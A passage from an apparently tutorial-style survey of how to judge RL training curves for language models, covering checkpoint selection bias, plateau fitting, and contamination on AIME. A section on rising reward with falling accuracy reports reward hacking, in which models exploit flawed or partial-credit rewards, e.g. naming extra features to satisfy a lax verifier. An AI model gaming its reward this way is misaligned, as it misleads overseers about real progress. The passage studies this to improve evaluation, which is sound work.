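| +0.50 | 4 |
| +0.25 | 5 |
| 0 | 16 |
| −0.25 | 3 |
| −0.50 | 1 |

The average gain is 9.2 points, with a standard error of 4.9 points. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 19, so the evidence falls just short of showing a gain on new questions of the same kind. The evidence for a gain on these 30 questions alone is stronger. If one pass by one checkpoint has a prediction error of 4.8 points, as in the earlier AIME example, the difference between the averages of two blocks of four checkpoints has an error of 3.4 points, and the gain is 2.7 times that error.

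On larger tests, researchers can also bootstrap the gain by resampling whole questions, keeping all of each question's results from both blocks together. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) uses 10,000 such samples and warns that treating results from different checkpoints as independent would inflate significance. This is the same mistake as pooling the 300 AIME answers earlier. In the example above, counting the 120 differences between paired checkpoints as separate questions would cut the error to about 3.8 points and wrongly make the gain look significant for new questions.

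A dip or jump in the curve may be a real change in the model or only sampling luck. Replaying the same checkpoints with new random seeds can help tell which. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of memory in agents that move through small simulated worlds, did this three more times for all 21 checkpoints of each run, leaving the weights unchanged. It needed new seeds because its original evaluations used fixed ones, so repeating them exactly would have reproduced every dip. If a dip reappears in the replays, it reflects the weights; otherwise it was noise.

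The last part of the test repeats the comparison across several training runs. Each run contributes one number, its gain from the early block to the late block. If three runs gain 9.2, 4.6 and 7.1 points, the average is 7.0, and the t-distribution gives a 95% interval of about 1 to 13 points. This interval applies to further runs of the same recipe on these 30 questions. To extend it to new questions, researchers need to resample both the questions and the runs.

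### Why an ordinary trend line misleads

A more familiar test is to fit a straight line to the scores and check whether its slope differs significantly from zero. The usual formula for the slope's standard error assumes that each score's deviation from the line is independent of the others. Checkpoints violate this assumption if the model's ability wanders during training, because a run that rises above the line tends to stay there for a while.

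Economists have long known about this problem. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, studied random walks, series in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. Nelson and Kang found that a straight line fitted to a random walk with no trend gives an R² of about 0.44, however long the series is. For a line through $m$ points, the t-statistic of the slope is

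$$t = \sqrt{\frac{R^2\,(m-2)}{1-R^2}}$$

With an R² of 0.44, the t-statistic for a linear trend is 3.8 with 20 checkpoints and 8.8 with 100, and a value of about 2 already counts as significant. Evaluating more checkpoints therefore makes a false trend look more certain. The Cochrane-Orcutt method, a standard correction for correlated errors, only partly solves the problem.

A training run is probably not a pure random walk, since the reward pushes it in a consistent direction. Wang, Liu and colleagues found R² values above 0.7 for RL weights, well above the 0.44 or so that a random walk would produce. For supervised fine-tuning of the same base model, the values centred on about 0.4, close to the random-walk figure. Even when the weights move in a consistent direction, though, the benchmark score can wander.

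If the score drifted upwards by chance, the late checkpoint would really be better than the early one, and a comparison of blocks would correctly show this. But researchers would be wrong to take the trend line as evidence that the recipe causes improvement, because a second run could just as easily drift downwards. They can only distinguish a chance rise from an effect of the recipe by repeating the run.

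### When the reward rises and accuracy falls

A trend can be real and repeatable but still be in the wrong quantity, such as training reward. Verma describes a run in which a 4-billion-parameter model got worse while its reward rose. The model was learning to answer questions with a search tool. Its reward was a weighted sum of five parts: rewards for a correct answer and for basing the answer on retrieved text, and penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed commands.

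| Step | Training reward | Exact-match accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | rising | 26.8% |
| 1,000 | about 0.50 | 19.9% |
| 1,302 | collapse | very poor |

Verma first suspected that the length limit was cutting off answers and doubled it, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416. It more likely collapsed because the model could earn the other four parts of the reward without answering correctly. At step 1,000 the model scored about 88% for basing its answers on retrieved text. Verma then multiplied those four parts by a factor that is zero for a completely wrong answer and grows as the answer improves, and reports that this fixed the problem.

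Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, give a more precise example, because they could calculate the true reward exactly. They trained a model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request by naming the features of the request that mattered. A flawed reward checked only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize naming extra ones. By the end of training, the flawed reward was 0.940, while the true score on 96 held-out cases had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One answer from late in training named eight features when only three mattered. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to 0.871, averaged over two seeds. In all ten replication runs with the flawed reward, the model ended below one trained on the exact reward. The shortfall exceeded two standard errors in seven of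 those runs, but its size varied a lot.

A faulty reward doesn't always have this effect. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) compares the reward a model receives from a faulty checker with the true reward, which a perfect checker would give. In some runs the true reward reached its normal level, but later. In others it levelled off below that level or eventually fell.

Reward and test score can also diverge when the checker works well. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) scored training and validation problems with the same reward. The validation reward peaked at 0.581 at step 430 and then diverged from the training reward, which the paper attributes to overfitting.

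Comparing reward curves between runs is also risky, because the runs may define reward differently. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three reward definitions. The version that gave 0.1 for a well-formatted wrong answer reached the highest training reward, 0.358, but its best exact-match rate during training was the lowest of the three, 20.5%. The strictest version reached a reward of 0.216 and a rate of 21.6%. The exact-match rates are too close to rank the three methods, but the rewards differ widely, mostly for reasons other than correctness.

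The remedy is to plot the training reward and a held-out score together. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) does this to check whether a rising reward leads to more programs that pass verification or only to more partial credit. In one run, almost all of the model's early reward was partial credit, but the share of held-out problems it solved later rose from 3.1% to 68.8%, which shows that partial credit was useful there.

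### How much the best checkpoint overstates a gain

Researchers usually have to choose one checkpoint to report from a curve of test scores. Picking the one with the highest score exaggerates the gain, for the same reason as picking the best of 11 temperatures. On a flat curve with independent errors, the highest of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The next table shows this bias for an AIME score with a prediction error of 4.8 points per evaluation run.

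| Checkpoints compared | Bias in standard errors | One answer per question | 64 answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.6 points | 0.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.4 points | 0.9 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.0 points | 1.1 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 10.8 points | 1.3 points |

A model that learned nothing could therefore appear to gain 9 points over its baseline. The bias is smaller if the curve really rises, because then only the later checkpoints have a real chance of the top score.

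Verma originally chose checkpoints for a search agent using about 36 questions per dataset. At step 750, the agent scored 66.7% on one dataset and 41.7% on another. On 500 questions from each, the same model scored 55.6% and 35.0%. The standard error of a score on 36 questions is about 8 points, so the original scores were roughly one standard error too high, in line with the table's values for choosing among a handful of checkpoints.

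Sampling more answers per question removes only part of the bias, because a checkpoint can also score highest by happening to suit the particular test questions. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this effect in 75 fine-tuning runs with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. Their models always gave the most likely answer, so there was no sampling noise. They randomly split each test's questions into two halves, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves. They repeated this for 200 splits of each test.

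| Where they measured the gain over the final checkpoint | Gain (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The half used for choosing | 1.33 | 0.92 to 1.80 |
| The other half | 0.05 | −0.22 to 0.34 |

Almost all of the apparent gain vanished on the other half. These tests had at least 500 questions, and the effect would probably be larger on a test with 30. The study is weaker evidence of how useful choosing a checkpoint is in RL, where a run can collapse and leave the final checkpoint much worse than an earlier one.

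Picking a different checkpoint for each test increases the bias further. In *PARETORSI-GYM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents gather fine-tuning data for a model over five rounds and tested the resulting models in five subjects. With one agent and one model, the final round scored an average of 0.3 points above the starting model. Taking the best round for each subject would raise the average gain to 3.2 points, but no single model achieved this. The paper clearly labels these best-round figures as not coming from a usable checkpoint.

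*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) compares three ways of choosing a checkpoint in RL. The paper tests four methods of branching a model's answers during training, two of them new, on three models in both mathematics and programming, for a total of 24 training runs. The main results use the checkpoint with the best average over the reported benchmarks, and an appendix recalculates them in two other ways. Averaging the appendix's figures for the old and new methods gives the following differences.

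| How to choose the checkpoint | Average score compared with a fixed step |
|---|---|
| The same fixed step for all runs being compared | 0 |
| The best average over the benchmarks | about +1.3 points |
| The best for each benchmark separately | about +1.8 points |

Some of the 1.3 points may be real, since a few runs could have peaked before the fixed step. The new methods led in mathematics on all three models whichever rule the paper used, and the old methods gained slightly more from using the best checkpoint, so the choice of checkpoint doesn't explain that lead. Smaller differences depended more on the rule. On one model, the two new methods scored 23.3 and 22.2 in mathematics at their best checkpoints, but both scored 21.2 at the fixed step. On another, all four methods were within 0.8 points of each other in programming, and their order changed with the rule. A lead of about a point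 between two best checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

### Choosing a checkpoint fairly

Choosing a checkpoint can be better than always using the last one. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied simulated control tasks, where performance often rises, falls and recovers within a run. Both the final model and the model with the best score in periodic tests could be considerably worse than the best model from the run. They recommend a separate validation stage with a limited budget.

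A small test can be a reasonable way to choose which checkpoint to release, but the winning score is a poor estimate of how good the model is. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes two released models, each with the top score in its run on a quick test of 19 items. The lowest-scoring checkpoint in these runs got 14. That range could be mostly noise, because a model with a constant 90% pass rate would get all 19 items right about 14% of the time and 14 or fewer right about 4% of the time. More reassuringly, each run had a series of consecutive checkpoints that all scored at least 18.

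The bias disappears if the questions used to choose the checkpoint are excluded from the reported score. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, picks the checkpoint with the highest success rate on validation tasks and uses the Terminal-Bench benchmark only for the final results. It applies the same rule to every rival method, so one that gets worse late in training can still be compared using an earlier checkpoint. *PragReST* (2026) generates a new set of questions for choosing the checkpoint, removes any that also appear in the training data, and scores every checkpoint on the same set.

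A small selection set may lead to a worse choice of checkpoint, but it doesn't inflate the reported score. In 60 of their mathematics runs, Chang and colleagues chose the checkpoint by its accuracy on separate validation questions. Using a little over 300 questions instead of 32 improved the chosen model's test score by 0.32 points. Even then, the chosen checkpoint scored only 0.01 points higher than the final one (interval −0.33 to 0.35). Choosing by validation loss, which measures how well the model predicts the written solutions, was 0.70 points worse than keeping the final checkpoint. They recommend always reporting the comparison with the final checkpoint, since beating a poor selection rule is a much weaker result.

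If researchers have only one set of questions, they can split it. *ItColBERT* lets the training program use half of the queries and uses the other half to decide whether a method worked. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) had 100 prompts in each of seven settings. It split them in half at random 200 times, chose a checkpoint on one half each time, and scored it on the other. The checkpoint chosen most often was the one used in the main results in six of the seven settings, and the scores on the second halves matched the reported ones. Splitting a single AIME would leave only 15 questions for each purpose, so validation questions from the training pool are a better choice.

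The simplest alternative is to fix the step before training starts and report whatever that checkpoint scores. This needs no extra questions, but the chosen step may be a poor one for some methods. Researchers should either fix the step in advance or choose it using separate questions, and they should use the same procedure for every method they compare. They should also publish the score of every checkpoint they evaluated, so readers can see whether the reported score is part of a broad plateau or a single spike.

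## Deciding whether a curve has levelled off

When researchers publish the score of every checkpoint, the highest scores are often near the end of the run. This may mean that training stopped while the model was still improving. If the late slope is real, a little more training would probably have raised the score a little more, but the slope doesn't show how long the rise would continue or where it would end.

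The block comparison from the previous section can test whether a curve is still rising if both blocks come from the later part of the run. In the AIME example, with one answer per question, the difference between blocks had a standard error of 3.4 points from sampling alone. With that much error, a late rise of 5 points is weak evidence of continuing improvement, and no change is equally weak evidence of a plateau, because the 95% interval around zero runs from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 7. Sampling 64 answers per question reduces the standard error to about 0.4 points, small enough to tell a slow rise from a flat line on these questions.

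### The same scores on two axes

Whether a curve looks flat depends partly on its horizontal axis. Suppose a model scores 28.0%, 33.3%, 40.0% and 46.7% after 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of compute.

| Stretch of training | Gain (points) | Gain per unit of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 units | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 2 to 4 units | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 to 8 units | 6.7 | 1.7 |

On a linear axis, the slope falls by two thirds and the curve seems to be nearing a ceiling. On a logarithmic axis, where every doubling has the same width, the slope increases slightly and then stays constant. Both plots are correct, but the linear one is better for judging how much the next 1,000 steps will add, and the logarithmic one for judging how much doubling the compute will add. A curve that still rises steadily on a logarithmic axis may need a great deal of compute to continue. Here, the next 6.7 points would take as much compute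 as all the training so far.

Plotting against steps instead of compute can also make progress late in a run look better than it is. *T1* (2026) trains an agent to work in a computer terminal, and the average length of an attempt grew from 11,500 to about 18,300 tokens during training. Late steps therefore processed about 60% more text than early ones.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues fitted their validation scores with a curve that levels off:

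$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R$ is the score after compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the score before RL. $A$ is the asymptote, the score the curve approaches with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, $A - R_0$. $B$ controls how steep the curve is. The model has made 90% of its gain at $9^{1/B}$ times $C_{\text{mid}}$, which is 9 times for $B = 1$ and 3 times for $B = 2$. A recipe can raise the score quickly and still have a low asymptote, because $A$ is independent of the other parameters in the formula.

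The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. With 1,000 validation questions and 16 answers to each, sampling noise was tiny, about 0.2 points per checkpoint if the prediction variance matched that of the earlier AIME example. Khatri and colleagues usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit because the score rises almost in a straight line then.

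A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run of the 8-billion-parameter model gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and later scores followed the curve closely as training continued to 100,000 GPU-hours. A fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a larger model's training also predicted its scores well up to 45,000.

This is good evidence that the end of a stable RL run can be predictable, but the second half of the largest run was fairly easy to predict. With the values listed for its batch size ($C_{\text{mid}}$ = 10,909 GPU-hours and $B$ = 1.70), the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The predicted rise over the second half was at most about 3 points, so a forecast of no change would also have been nearly right.

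The saturating curve clearly beat a power law, the usual choice in pretraining research. Fitted to the same stretch of training, the power law gave a ceiling of 100%, which fell to 74% when Khatri and colleagues left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours. The saturating curve gave 64.5% both times. The estimated ceiling can therefore depend heavily on the formula that researchers choose.

### How certain a fitted ceiling is

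The ±0.02 (2 percentage point) spread mentioned earlier is Khatri and colleagues' error margin for a fitted ceiling. They based it on three stable 16,000 GPU-hour runs of ScaleRL, their recommended recipe, whose ceilings varied by at most ±0.015. Many of the study's comparisons of single design choices used only about 4,000 GPU-hours, when ScaleRL had made about 70% of its gain, so their ceilings are probably less certain. The fitting procedure also considered only ceilings between 45% and 80%, which was reasonable for these runs but would have missed a higher ceiling.

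Calculating the model's last layer in the more precise FP32 format raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61% in an early comparison. When the researchers removed this step from the complete recipe in a 16,000-hour run, the ceiling changed by less than the error margin. They argue that the other parts of the recipe had made FP32 less important for this model. That may be right, but uncertainty in the early fits could account for some of the difference between the two results.

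The study also found that settings that learn faster at first can end lower.

| Run | $C_{\text{mid}}$ (GPU-hours) | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 14,000-token output limit, batch size 768 | 2,542 | 61.0% |
| The same with a 32,000-token limit | 11,272 | 64.5% |
| The same with batch size 2,048 | 10,909 | 64.5% |

After 5,000 GPU-hours, the fitted curves put the first run at 79% of its total gain and the other two at about 20% of theirs. A researcher who compared the runs at that point would have chosen the one with the lowest ceiling. The 3.5-point difference is larger than the error margin, though not by much. The extended runs make it more convincing, because the long-output run did overtake the short one. (In small-batch runs, outside benchmarks stalled early while the validation score kept rising.)

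### One short curve, two ceilings

A fit to half of a run works well if that half already includes most of the gain, but much less well if the run stops early. Suppose two hypothetical models both start at 20%. The first has a ceiling of 60%, with $B$ = 1 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 4. The second has a ceiling of 90%, with $B$ = 0.82 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 11.7. The last column of the table extends a straight line drawn through the first model's scores at 1 and 4 units on a logarithmic axis.

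| Compute | Ceiling of 60% | Ceiling of 90% | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0 | 28.2 | 28.0 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 40.0 | 40.5 | 40.0 |
| 8 | 46.7 | 49.6 | 46.0 |
| 16 | 52.0 | 59.5 | 52.0 |
| 32 | 55.6 | 68.7 | 58.0 |
| 100 | 58.5 | 79.7 | 67.9 |

At the first three points, the two models differ by at most about half a percentage point. Noise would hide this difference on AIME, and it would be barely detectable even on Khatri and colleagues' validation set. By 100 units, the gap is 21 percentage points. A short rising curve does not determine its ceiling, however well a formula fits it. The straight line stays within a percentage point of the first model up to 16 units, but it has no ceiling and would pass 100% shortly after 4,096 units.

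Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, ran into this problem with real models. They used chess puzzles because small models can learn chess, which made it affordable to run RL from 36 different starting points. Most runs were too short to level off, and the asymptote was "weakly identified", meaning that very different values fitted the data about equally well. They therefore fitted a straight line on a logarithmic axis:

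$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + b\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the score at a chosen reference amount of compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$, and $b$ is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. If the score really follows the saturating curve, the slope near the reference point is

$$b \approx B \ln(10)\,\frac{R_{\text{ref}} - R_0}{A - R_0}\,(A - R_{\text{ref}})$$

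The slope depends on the steepness of the curve, the share of the gain already made and the room left below the ceiling, so the slope alone is not enough to determine any one of them. At 4 units, the two hypothetical models have similar slopes, 23 and 27 points per tenfold increase, but one has 20 points left to gain and the other has 49.

Shen and colleagues fitted ceilings only for their 20-million-parameter models, whose runs did begin to level off. The ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% across ten runs. They estimate that fitting ceilings for larger models would take about ten times as much RL compute per run. They also warn against reading the straight line as evidence that improvement is unlimited.

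Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the two formulas by extending real runs. They trained a 14-billion-parameter base model on 48,000 mathematics problems, then trained it again from the start with 5,000 programming problems added. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99. They then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

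The mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line than the mixed run, which levelled off. The line increasingly overestimated the mixed run's average score and its scores on MATH500, AIME and a planning test. The quality of the early fits had not indicated which run would level off. There was only one run of each kind, so the difference may have come from the added problems or from chance. Forecasts for individual programming and planning tests were also less reliable than those for mathematics.

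### Why a run stops improving

Even a real plateau shows only the limit of one recipe on one set of training questions. In *Steer, Don't Tell* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model had stopped improving under ordinary RL. A different training signal then raised its average accuracy to 66.8%, 4.9 points higher than continuing with RL. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 57.4%, compared with 52.2%. These are peak scores, so luck probably inflates them somewhat, but the larger model's gain appeared on all three of its benchmarks.

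A plateau often means that the training questions have become too easy, so that more groups of answers earn identical rewards and give GRPO nothing to learn from. If the model has a chance $p$ of answering a question correctly and writes $G$ answers, the probability of such a group is

$$P(\text{no signal}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With groups of eight, the probability is below 1% when $p$ is 0.5, 43% when $p$ is 0.9 and 92% when $p$ is 0.99. As the model masters its training questions, more of each batch is wasted, even if harder questions could still teach it something. This appears in training logs as a falling share of groups with mixed results.

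In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained each model only on problems it had answered correctly eight times out of eight. They replaced two of the eight answers in each group with wrong ones that the model wrote on request. The table gives average scores on eight tests.

| Model | Before RL | Ordinary GRPO | GRPO with added wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 28.2% | 28.9% | 31.5% |
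| 4 billion parameters | 35.8% | 38.7% | 41.2% |

The larger model gained 3 points even from ordinary GRPO, so it evidently could still learn from these problems, perhaps because the selection included some it had not fully learned. A model with a 95% chance of solving a problem will get it right eight times in a row about two thirds of the time, and can still make useful mistakes on it later. The results table doesn't report the spread between training runs, so the extra gain of about 2.5 points from the wrong answers is only suggestive.

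A shortage of signal doesn't explain every plateau. Mendi and Bent saw no meaningful improvement from RL in their conversation model and suspected that too many groups had identical rewards. They substantially increased the usable signal, but the plateau remained.

A run can also stall while the model still gets many training questions wrong. Entropy measures how varied the model's choices of the next token are. If it collapses, the model writes nearly the same answer every time, so all the answers in a group get the same reward even on unsolved questions. This can happen very early, as in one of Verma's search agents, where entropy collapsed at step 30. Checking the groups with identical rewards can help distinguish this from questions that are too easy. If nearly all of those groups are entirely correct, the model needs harder questions. If many are entirely wrong, the questions may be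 out of reach or the model may have stopped exploring, and low entropy suggests that it has stopped exploring.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting the training temperature so that entropy stays around 0.3. But a decline in entropy does not prove that a curve has stalled. Khatri and colleagues saw entropy fall in all their runs, and it followed nearly the same path at batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 even though the fitted ceilings were 3.5 points apart.

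The output limit in training can also hold down the score, because the model can't finish problems that need longer answers. Liu and colleagues raised the limit in stages from 8,000 to 16,000, 24,000 and 32,000 tokens, so a flat score in the first stage would be a poor guide to the score in the last. Excluding unfinished answers from the update helped at the two lower limits, made little difference at 24,000 tokens and could hurt at 32,000. Khatri and colleagues found that training usually became unstable when 10–15% of answers hit the limit, and performance then didn't recover without intervention.

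The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, can flatten a curve by itself. Many training schedules reduce it towards zero, so the model almost stops changing at the planned end of the run. Khatri and colleagues kept it constant after a short warm-up, which rules out this explanation for their plateaus. When Du, Tang and colleagues restarted training from an apparent plateau with a constant learning rate, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% (*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, 2026).

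Some flat stretches end without any change to the training recipe. Between steps 20 and 60, the agent in *T1* solved 55.1% to 57.3% of 89 tasks, a range of two tasks. It then reached 61.8% at step 70 and 64.0% at step 110. This rise is larger than the variation between repeated evaluations of one checkpoint, so it is probably real for these tasks. It is less certain for new tasks, because a score on 89 tasks has a standard error of about 5 points and 64.0% was the highest score in the run.

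### Two claims of continuing gains

Runwal and colleagues report that scores on several mathematics and programming tests often kept improving late in training. Some of their curves oscillate around a rising average, so the late slope has to be tested against the noise before it can support any forecast. One of the tests is AIME, where a curve based on few answers per question could easily show this pattern by chance. If the slope is real, it supports their suggestion that further RL is worth trying, but it doesn't show how much there is left to gain.

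According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta's April 2026 report on its Muse Spark model describes training scores that rise in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of RL steps. Such a line would help with planning, since it gives an expected gain for each doubling of steps. But training scores can rise when test scores don't, and a run that is about to level off can look straight for several doublings, as the 60% model did.

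Either claim could be true. Gains can continue for a long time, and Khatri and colleagues' largest run was still improving slightly after 7,000 steps. But the slope late in a run isn't enough to tell whether the run has 20 points left to gain or 49.

### Publishing a forecast and extending the run

The most convincing test is to publish a forecast, continue the run with the same settings and compare the result with the forecast. The forecast should give a score and an interval at a stated amount of compute, along with two simple baselines, a flat line and a straight line on a logarithmic axis. A small error means little if a flat line would have done as well. Shen and colleagues predicted the scores of runs left out of their fit with a typical error of 1 to 2 points, but the average R² within runs was negative, which they attribute to runs whose scores hardly changed.

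How far to extend the run depends on which forecasts the researchers want to tell apart. In the hypothetical example, if they double the compute from 4 to 8 units, the forecasts with ceilings of 60% and 90% differ by 2.9 points, which a large validation set can detect. Telling the forecast with a 60% ceiling from a straight line requires a much longer run, because the two are equal at 16 units and only 2.4 points apart at 32 units, eight times the original compute.

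An option that needs less compute is to leave the last part of an existing run out of the fit. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) fits its curves to the first 71% of each run on average and checks them on the rest. This can expose a bad fit, but the held-out part covers only about half a doubling of compute. For unstable runs that the curve doesn't fit, the paper uses the highest observed score as the ceiling. That score may be too high because of luck or too low because a more stable run would have scored higher, so it isn't comparable with a fitted asymptote.

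*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) shows why extending a run is worthwhile even without a fitted curve. Its main experiments train a model for 200 steps to suggest concepts that help another model solve mathematics problems. To check whether 200 steps were enough, the researchers continued two versions to 750 and 900 steps. At step 200, one version led the other on pass@128 by 38.6% to 35.3%. The other caught up by about step 300, and both then stayed between roughly 38% and 40%. Around step 750, the early leader fell to about 28% and only partly recovered. A curve fitted to the first 200 steps could not have predicted that fall, though it might have predicted the plateau.

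Researchers who can't extend a run can still report the slope near the end of the curve with its error, for example "3 points over the last doubling of compute, plus or minus 1". Readers can then judge whether another doubling would be worthwhile.

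## Testing the gain on new questions

A gain can be statistically significant, repeatable and still growing when training ends, yet apply only to the questions on the test. Error bars for performance on new questions are valid only if the test is a representative sample of such questions. That condition fails if the test questions appeared in the training data, or if researchers chose their training recipe because it scored well on them.

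### From the training pool to another subject

Researchers can measure a gain at increasing distances from the training questions.

| Where the score rises | What the gain shows | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | The model earns more reward on them | Memorised answers, better formatting |
| Held-out questions from the same pool | Learning carries over to similar questions | Habits that suit only this pool |
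| An older outside test | Learning carries over to somebody else's questions | Contamination, or a recipe tuned to this test |
| A contest held after the data cut-off | Learning carries over to questions the model hasn't seen | Near-copies online, luck on a small test |
| Another subject | Learning carries over beyond mathematics | Better formatting, more finished answers |

The relevant cut-off is the date of the newest data used in any stage of training, including RL. AIME 2025 took place in February 2025, so it was new to the Qwen2.5 models that many RL papers start from, but not to a model trained on data from 2026. The lack of a gain in the last row only limits how broad the claim can be, because a model can become much better at mathematics without improving at chemistry.

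A gain in one row doesn't guarantee a gain in the next. In the runs of Khatri and colleagues, validation and outside benchmark scores were correlated overall, but with small batches the outside scores stalled while the validation score kept rising. This didn't happen with larger batches. Longer outputs, fewer cut-off answers and a larger model also seemed to help gains carry over, but the researchers didn't investigate this fully.

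The outside test for the largest runs, AIME 2024, had been online for well over a year, so the model may have seen the questions. A stalled score on such a test is still a useful warning, but a rising score is weaker evidence of a real gain.

### The same models on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested each of their models on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. LIMR, an RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, beat its baseline on AIME 2024, 30.7% to 20.7%, but scored below it on AIME 2025, 7.8% to 8.7%. The researchers attribute the large drops in RL-trained models' scores between the two years to overfitting.

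LIMR's score fell by 22.9 points between the 2024 and 2025 questions, but this proves little by itself, because the baseline also fell by 12.0 points without any RL. The 2025 questions may be harder for these models, or the baseline may have seen some of the 2024 questions. Comparing the gains over the baseline on each year's questions makes more sense, but those gains need adjusting too, because a ten-point gain is harder to achieve when a model starts at 8.7% on a harder test.

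One way to adjust is to assume that training multiplies the odds of a correct answer, $p/(1-p)$, by the same factor on both tests. On AIME 2024 the factor is

$$\frac{0.307/0.693}{0.207/0.793} = 1.70$$

The baseline's odds on AIME 2025 are 0.087/0.913, or 0.095. Multiplying by 1.70 gives 0.162, which corresponds to a score of 0.162/1.162, or 13.9%. The harder test therefore explains why a gain of 10.0 points might shrink to 5.2, but not why it would disappear. (The assumption is only rough. If a test consisted of a few easy questions and many impossible ones, no realistic amount of training would move the score much.)

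Whether 30 questions are enough to distinguish LIMR's 7.8% from the predicted 13.9% depends on what is being claimed. In a single run, a model whose true accuracy is 13.9% would get two or fewer questions right about 19% of the time. Averaging ten runs removes most of the luck of a single run. The 6.1-point shortfall then has an error of about 2.4 points, including the uncertainty in the prediction, so LIMR very probably does worse than predicted on these particular questions.

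For a conclusion about new contests in general, the choice of questions also adds error. If the per-question differences have the standard deviation of 0.2 used earlier, the standard error grows to about 4.2 points, and the shortfall is only 1.5 standard errors. Detecting a shortfall of this size reliably would take about 85 new questions, even if the 13.9% were exactly right.

Applying the same calculation to other models in the table gives a mixed picture.

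| Trained model | AIME 2024, before and after RL | AIME 2025, before RL | Predicted after RL | Measured after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR | 20.7 → 30.7 | 8.7 | 13.9 | 7.8 |
| Oat-Zero 7B | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 | 12.4 | 8.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Math 7B | 20.7 → 22.7 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 10.7 |
| STILL-3 | 28.7 → 34.7 | 22.3 | 27.5 | 24.0 |
| FastCuRL | 28.7 → 36.3 | 22.3 | 28.9 | 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 30.3 |

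DeepScaleR's gain carried over in full. FastCuRL's mostly did too, although Hochlehnert and colleagues cite it as a sign of overfitting. Its gain of 4.7 points on AIME 2025 is 2.3 times the sampling error. Open Reasoner Zero can't go in the table because its baseline scored zero on AIME 2025, which leaves no odds to multiply, but it reached 15.7%, the clearest gain on new questions in the study. The conclusion that RL gains vanish on AIME 2025 is therefore too broad. It fits LIMR and Oat-Zero, but they share a baseline, and if that baseline's 8.7% was unusually lucky, both would look worse than they are.

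LIMR's result could be due to chance. It could also be due to overfitting, since LIMR's developers reported AIME 2024 scores and may have preferred settings that did well on that test. The third possible explanation is contamination, which other researchers have tested for directly.

### Completing questions from memory

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first part of each test question and checked whether they could write the rest word for word. The table shows how often two models did so when given the first 60% of a question. LiveMathBench, here in its May 2025 version, is a collection of newer problems.

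| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0% | 0% |

The first three rows are hard to explain without contamination. Given the same partial questions from MATH-500, the Qwen model also gave the correct final answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's rate was 2%.

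For AIME 2024, 20% means six questions. LIMR's ten-point gain is three questions, so better recall of those six could account for all of it. Question-level results would show whether the extra correct answers are among the six. Recall is a poor explanation for LIMR's gains on other benchmarks, however. The Qwen model could complete almost none of the Minerva questions, yet LIMR scored 34.9% there, compared with 17.3% for its baseline. Better formatting may explain some of that gain.

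### Gains from random and wrong rewards

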